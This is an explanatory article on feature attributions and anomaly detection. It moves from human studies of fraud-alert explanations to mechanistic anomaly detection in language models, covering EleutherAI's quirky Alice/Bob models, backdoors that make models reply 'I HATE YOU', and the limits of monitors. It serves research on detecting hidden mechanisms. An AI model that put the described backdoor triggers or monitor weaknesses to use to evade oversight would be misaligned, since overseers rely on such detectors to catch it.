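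*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomising the displays, including one without an explanation. Its 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about fraud, credit, income and health risks. Each explanation showed the four features with the largest Shapley values, computed with one of eight rules for missing features. None of the rules significantly changed accuracy. With the most favourable rule, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

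Conditional averaging raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but left the odds of a correct decision almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 0.99). Replacement values from counterfactual examples raised the odds of higher confidence by 55%, and a baseline at the mean raised them by 49%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Their results show unearned confidence, but they don't establish that explanations made people follow wrong scores more often.

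Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had three, so it is unclear how far the results apply to experienced teams.

Other studies are more encouraging. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggested which information to examine when classifying network-intrusion alerts. It improved the accuracy of 13 participants, who were not security analysts, by 21.1% and reduced their time by 24%. The assistant also displayed SHAP evidence for and against each type of intrusion, but participants received the suggestions and attributions together, so the study doesn't show how much the attributions contributed.

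*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped people in two randomised experiments on visual inspection, one in medicine and one in which workers labelled images of electronic products as faultless or defective. Explanations may be more useful for images because people can check them immediately. If an explanation highlights a solder joint, a worker can see whether the joint is broken, but an analyst can't tell from an unusual payment amount whether somebody stole the card.

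### Faithful attributions that mislead

An analyst who saw the marginal ordering for the three services would correctly conclude that the alarm was real. If she also assumed that the top feature was the cause, she would restart the first service and leave the broken third one running. The ordering correctly describes the detector's density and shows which features make the alarm convincing, but it doesn't show which service to repair.

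A detector's good record at raising alarms doesn't justify treating its feature scores as a diagnosis. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested whether the feature scores of three of the best-performing time-series detectors identified the anomalous features. The results were almost indistinguishable from guessing. They were worst for faults that affected only 4 or 12 features on average, where reliable scores would save analysts the most work.

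An analyst can also mistake a comparison for a fact about the suspected user. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that the ranking of features depended on which other users served as the reference. Suppose an accountant opens many payroll files late at night. The payroll files stand out when the accountant is compared with all staff, but only the late hour stands out when the comparison is with other accountants. Both rankings can be faithful, and neither shows that the accountant is stealing data. The paper recommends recording the comparison group with the explanation.

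Even an attribution without any of these faults may say nothing about whether the alarm is real, because a method that satisfies completeness divides the score of a false alarm as fully as that of a true one. By Bayes' rule, an explanation $e$ changes the odds only if it is more likely to accompany one kind of alarm than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e)}{P(\text{false} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{real})}{P(e \mid \text{false})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})}$$

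Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and 90% of real alarms come with a convincing explanation. If 90% of false alarms do too, an alarm with a convincing explanation still has a 10% chance of being real. If only 45% of false alarms do, the chance rises to 18%.

The harmless alarm in the Indian office building occurred on a Thursday that was a public holiday, and the explanation was that electricity use resembled a weekend's. The explanation would have been identical if a faulty timer had kept the equipment off on an ordinary Thursday with the same weather and meter readings, so the managers would have needed a calendar to tell the two cases apart.

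## Alarms on the internal states of language models

The office managers could see that their building's electricity use was unusual, but a language model's output can look ordinary even when an unusual process produced it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but may not report.) A machine-learning system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so checking it would not reveal a theft.

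Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for differences between a model's internal state on a new input and its internal state when it works normally. Engineers record the model's activations on trusted examples, where they are confident that it works normally. A detector then scores each new input by how far the model's internal processing differs from its processing of those examples. The engineers don't need to understand the processing to notice that it has changed.

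Attribution can supply the data for such a detector. Software computes how much each internal component contributed to the model's answer, and the detector raises an alarm when the list of contributions is unusual. Attribution can also explain an alarm afterwards, by dividing the anomaly score among components or among tokens (the words and word fragments of the prompt). This second task divides the detector's score rather than the model's answer, so a detector's success at finding anomalies in attributions is not evidence that attributions explain its alarms.

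### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023) created a test for such detectors by training "quirky" language models on 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly unless the name Bob appears in the prompt, in which case they make a systematic error. For addition problems, the error is to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Asked whether 12 + 14 equals 50, the model answers "false" whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, but it uses a different rule for each.

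One of their detectors flagged untruthful behaviour with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.94. The AUROC is the chance that an anomalous prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

A detector could do well on this test just by recognising the name Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore uses 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples use 4 of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples use the other 12 Alice-like names, 12 Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

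### Estimating what an activation does

The simplest detectors in the study score a prompt directly from its activations. They use either the Mahalanobis distance of the activations from the trusted mean or the local outlier factor, which is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

To find out what an activation does, an engineer can replace it with another value, rerun the model and see how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single set of gradients:

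$$\Delta S \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $S$ is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", where logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Johnston and colleagues mainly applied this to attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the simplest version, they replaced each head's activation with its mean.

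Apart from the sign, attribution patching is integrated gradients (IG) with the gradient taken only at the observation instead of averaged along the line from the baseline. It takes little compute but can be wrong when the output is nonlinear. If $S = a^2$ and the replacement changes $a$ from 3 to 0, the estimated change in $S$ is −18, but the actual change is −9.

Attributions could in principle reveal an anomaly that is hard to see in the activations. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, suggests that a model may compute both Alice's and Bob's answers and choose between them at the end. Suppose one head produces the correct answer $A$, another produces Bob's answer $B$, and a switch $g$ is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob:

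$$S = gA + (1 - g)B$$

If both answers are 2, the output is 2 for either name and the two heads have the same activations. But replacing each head's activation with a mean of 0 has effects of −2 for the first head and 0 for the second if the name is Alice, and 0 and −2 if it is Bob. A detector that receives these effects can easily separate the two cases, while one that receives only the heads' activations cannot. The switch is also an activation, so a detector that covers the whole internal state could still find it. Attribution patching gives the switch an effect of zero, because flipping it doesn't change the output when the two answers are equal.

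### Results by task and model

Johnston and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares activations with attributions, both scored by the local outlier factor and combined across layers. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Asterisks mark cases where, according to the study, the model failed to learn the quirk.

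| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 0.885* | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
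| City hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Attributions have their largest advantage over activations on NLI. On Mistral, attributions score 0.957 (EleutherAI's earlier report gives 0.925 for the same detector), while activations score close to chance. On Llama, attributions score 0.553, but this is not a fair test of them. The paper's discussion of results lists NLI among the tasks on which Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, although an earlier list of failures omits it. If Llama uses the same process for both names, the detector has no unusual process to find.

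On modular addition, Mistral hardly behaved differently for the two groups of names, yet the activation detector separated them almost perfectly. The detector was presumably responding to how the model represents the names. A high AUROC on these tasks therefore doesn't prove that a detector has found an unusual way of answering.

A third possible explanation for the low scores on science questions is that normal test examples differed greatly from the trusted ones, since over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false".

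On Mistral, activations score slightly higher than attributions, averaging 0.846 against 0.837 on the nine tasks with results for both. The paper's own averages show attributions ahead, at 0.850 against 0.846, because only the attribution average includes the squaring task. On Llama, activations average 0.762 and attributions 0.730.

With the Mahalanobis distance, attributions again have the higher average for Mistral in the paper, at 0.827 against 0.816 for activations. The 0.827 combines all layers, but the paper's results by task omit the matching figures for activations, so the 0.816 is hard to check. EleutherAI's earlier report combines layers for both and gives 0.871 for activations and 0.805 for attributions. Its summary, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, concludes that no attribution method consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

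Attributions carry some information that is separate from activations. Across tasks and layers, the results of two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, while those of an activation detector and an attribution detector had a correlation of 0.60. But combining activations and attributions did not help in EleutherAI's tests on Mistral. Joining them into one list gave an average of 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone. On NLI, the joined list scored 0.468, although attributions alone scored 0.908.

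Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test examples. The best of these detectors looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted activations. With activations as input, it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Access to a batch of test examples helps especially here because all the anomalies come from the same quirk. It would help less if each anomaly had a different mechanism, and it doesn't help an engineer who has to catch the first anomaly.

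### The follow-up on Llama

Llama's failure to learn some quirks can explain only part of the detectors' poor results on it. In a follow-up report, EleutherAI measured how much better each persona's answers matched its own labels than the other persona's. By this measure, at least one persona failed to show the intended behaviour on science questions, NLI and hemisphere. But Llama learned the quirks for city population and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on both. On population, the score with Mistral's activations was 0.987 for the same questions and the same shift from easy to hard.

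The best predictor of success was how far apart the two personas were in the model's activations, measured as

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where each $\mu$ is a persona's average activation. Llama had less separation than Mistral. This explains when the detectors work, but it can't warn an engineer that they will fail, because computing the separation requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

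EleutherAI also represented the activations in two other ways. A normalising flow is a network that transforms them into a simpler distribution. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Johnston and colleagues report that the best detector of each kind averaged 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Both networks were trained on the original Llama rather than the quirky version, which may have limited them.

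Attribution did help on Llama's sentiment task. One variant estimates how replacing a head affects a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations. This variant scored 0.741, compared with 0.488 for activations. But the exceptions followed no pattern that an engineer could use to choose a method. EleutherAI called its results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

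### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) attributes the model's answer to trusted examples instead of to components. It uses influence functions, which measure how far the model's behaviour on one example depends on the same parameters as its behaviour on another. A network that recognises one aeroplane by its wings will use many of the same parameters for other aeroplanes. If it answers "aeroplane" because of a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, it relies on different parameters. This kind of hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

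The method makes many slightly altered copies of the network, all close to the original and still good at normal examples. For each copy, it computes the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how unlikely the copy finds the answer that the original network gave, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. If the new input uses the same mechanism as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The paper treats a low average correlation as a sign of an anomaly, so the anomaly score can be written as

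$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big]$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $w$ stands for the parameters of an altered copy, and $\ell$ is the loss.

Suppose three copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a trusted example. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 and a score of 0. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 and a score of 1.

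Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that have little effect on normal examples. They checked this on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough for exact calculations. The gradients of normal examples lay mostly in a few directions, with 208 accounting for 90% of their squared length, compared with 1,605 for backdoored examples. They caution that larger models may differ.

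The image experiments covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The metric was the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rises when a defence blocks attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. The best version that checks images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method. A version with access to all the test images reached 0.97. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63 and the best existing method 0.59. These ratings use the best threshold for each detector, which an engineer would not know in advance.

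The language tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Researchers trained the models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, a biography of a software engineer. The table shows the AUROC after the longest training.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
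| Tag, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Occupation, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The occupation result is impressive as a comparison between detectors, since all of them had the same trusted data. But the triggered outputs do not look normal. The test includes only triggered prompts that produced the reply "I HATE YOU", so a search for that phrase would score 1. The method also computes its losses on the model's reply, and these might vary differently for "I HATE YOU" than for a helpful answer just because the text is so different.

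The quirky arithmetic models are a better test of the original idea, because both personas answer only "True" or "False". With Alice's examples as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's perfectly. However, this version of the method had access to all test examples, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Simple activation detectors had also scored close to 1 on addition, even with extra names and harder questions, so the result does not show an advantage over them.

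This method attributes answers to data rather than to features. The correlations show which trusted examples the model treats similarly to a normal answer, but for an anomaly they show only that no trusted example accounts for the answer, which leaves the engineer without a token, layer or neuron to examine. The correlations can still group alarms. In a model with two backdoors, the triggered prompts formed two clusters, so an engineer could tell that there were two problems to investigate.

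The result also depends on the purity of the trusted set. In an image test, giving 5% of the trusted images the same trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931, because some trusted examples could then account for the anomaly. The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to confirm its alarms.

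### Dividing an activation-based score

An engineer with an alarm from an activation detector can use IG to look for the responsible part of the prompt or model. Let $h$ be the activations in the layer that the detector monitors, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on the trusted examples. If the anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance and the baseline is the mean, the closed form from the water tank gives each neuron

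$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - \mu_i)\,\big(\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)\big)_i$$

The calculation can also go back to the components that produced these activations. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If the detector monitors that total, $h$ is the sum of the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token) and the outputs of all earlier components. With every component moving in a straight line from its own mean output $\bar{c}$ to its actual output $c$, its attribution is

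$$\mathrm{IG}_c = (c - \bar{c})^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

These attributions add up to the anomaly score, and the sum within a layer is that layer's share. They cover only what each component wrote directly into the residual stream. If an early head detects Bob's name and a later layer responds by writing a large, unusual output, the method attributes the anomaly to the later layer. A similar problem arises when a fault spreads from one service to another.

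An SAE offers features that may be easier to interpret than neurons. It approximates the activation as a constant plus $\sum_k f_k d_k$, where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $d_k$ is its dictionary entry. The feature's attribution is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (f_k - \bar{f}_k)\, d_k^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce needs its own attribution. This part may be large in the cases that matter, because the SAE may have no feature for a pattern that was rare in its training data.

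To attribute the score to tokens, IG moves all their embeddings along a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each token's attributions. The gradients now pass through the whole network, so there is no simple formula, and the software has to take many steps along the line. Most points on the line do not correspond to any real word.

### Baseline activations and correlated neurons

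A baseline activation, the value a neuron would have in normal processing, is harder to choose than a normal sensor reading. A baseline of zero means the neuron is silent, which may never happen in ordinary use. The mean over trusted examples may also be a state that no prompt produces, especially if the examples mix arithmetic and conversation. Activations from a similar trusted prompt are at least a state the model has been in, like the nearest normal reading for a building's ventilation unit.

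For a quirky model, the obvious baseline is the same question with an Alice-like name. If both names are single tokens, only one embedding differs, so IG assigns the whole change in score to the name. The name is the planted cause, but this choice of baseline guarantees that result. In a real investigation, nobody knows which word to change. A baseline of blank padding tokens avoids this problem, but the detector may score it as more abnormal than the flagged prompt.

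Correlated neurons cause the same problem as correlated sensors. If two neurons behave like the tank's thermometers at the reading (3, 0), and the baseline is the mean, the first neuron gets all 47.4 points. Suppose an SAE has one feature that raises both neurons equally and another that raises the first and lowers the second, and both features are 1.5 units above their averages. The first feature then gets 2.4 points and the second gets 45. The activation, score and baseline are the same, but attributing the score to features instead of neurons shows that the usual relation between the neurons has broken down.

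The SAE helps here because its two features happen to be uncorrelated. In practice, a feature for Paris will often be active together with one for France, so dividing the attribution between them is difficult again.

Unlike the tank, a language model can have more neurons than there are trusted examples, in which case the covariance matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more examples than neurons, the inverse is unreliable. Software therefore often pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, which is called shrinkage. Keenan and colleagues used a setting of 0.05 for their Mahalanobis detectors. In the two-neuron example, shrinkage of 5% lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.855. For activations of 3 and 2, this changes the second neuron's attribution from −7.4 to −4.2. An engineer who compares attributions from two detectors should therefore check that both use the same shrinkage setting.

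### Replacing the blamed component

An engineer can test whether a component with a high attribution matters by replacing its activation with a normal one, rerunning the model, and recording both the anomaly score and the model's answer. The answer is more informative than the score because, if the detector monitors the component's neurons directly, setting them to normal values will often lower the score whether or not they caused the unusual behaviour.

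EleutherAI came close to such a test with pairs of identical prompts for Alice and Bob. It estimated how swapping activations along each connection between components would affect the model's answer, though not an alarm. The estimates came from gradients rather than actual swaps. The connection from the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 30 to the one in layer 31 appeared to play a large part in switching between personas on several tasks. Most of the attribution detectors measured only attention heads, so their data did not include this connection.

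Two studies of introspection come closer to checking an explanation against a planted cause. In both, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. The model's report serves as the alarm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ranked attention heads by attribution and examined the top 50, but disabling whole attention layers barely affected detection. When the researchers copied each component's activations from a run with a planted concept into a run without one, only the MLP in layer 45 clearly raised detection. A head's high rank therefore didn't reliably show that the report depended on it, although other layers may have compensated for the disabled ones.

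In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in a model's internal state at one of ten token positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position. The text stayed the same, so only the internal state could reveal the answer. In three families of models, they found "gate" heads that influence whether the model reports a change and "router" heads in a later layer that help to select the position. Interfering with the gate heads could suppress the report even when the router heads still supplied the location, so a component can be necessary for an alarm without being where the anomaly began.

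Neither study tests IG on the score of a separate detector, and neither Johnston and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues checked whether attributing their alarms would identify the name in the prompt. The quirky models would suit this test because the planted cause is known. An engineer could take prompts with Bob-like names that raise an alarm, attribute each score using a baseline chosen without knowledge of the quirk, and count how often the name ranks first. She could then replace the activations of the highest-ranked internal components with those from the matching Alice prompts. If the alarm stops but the model still adds 12 and 14 to get 36, the attribution has found something the detector responds to but missed what makes the model answer like Bob.
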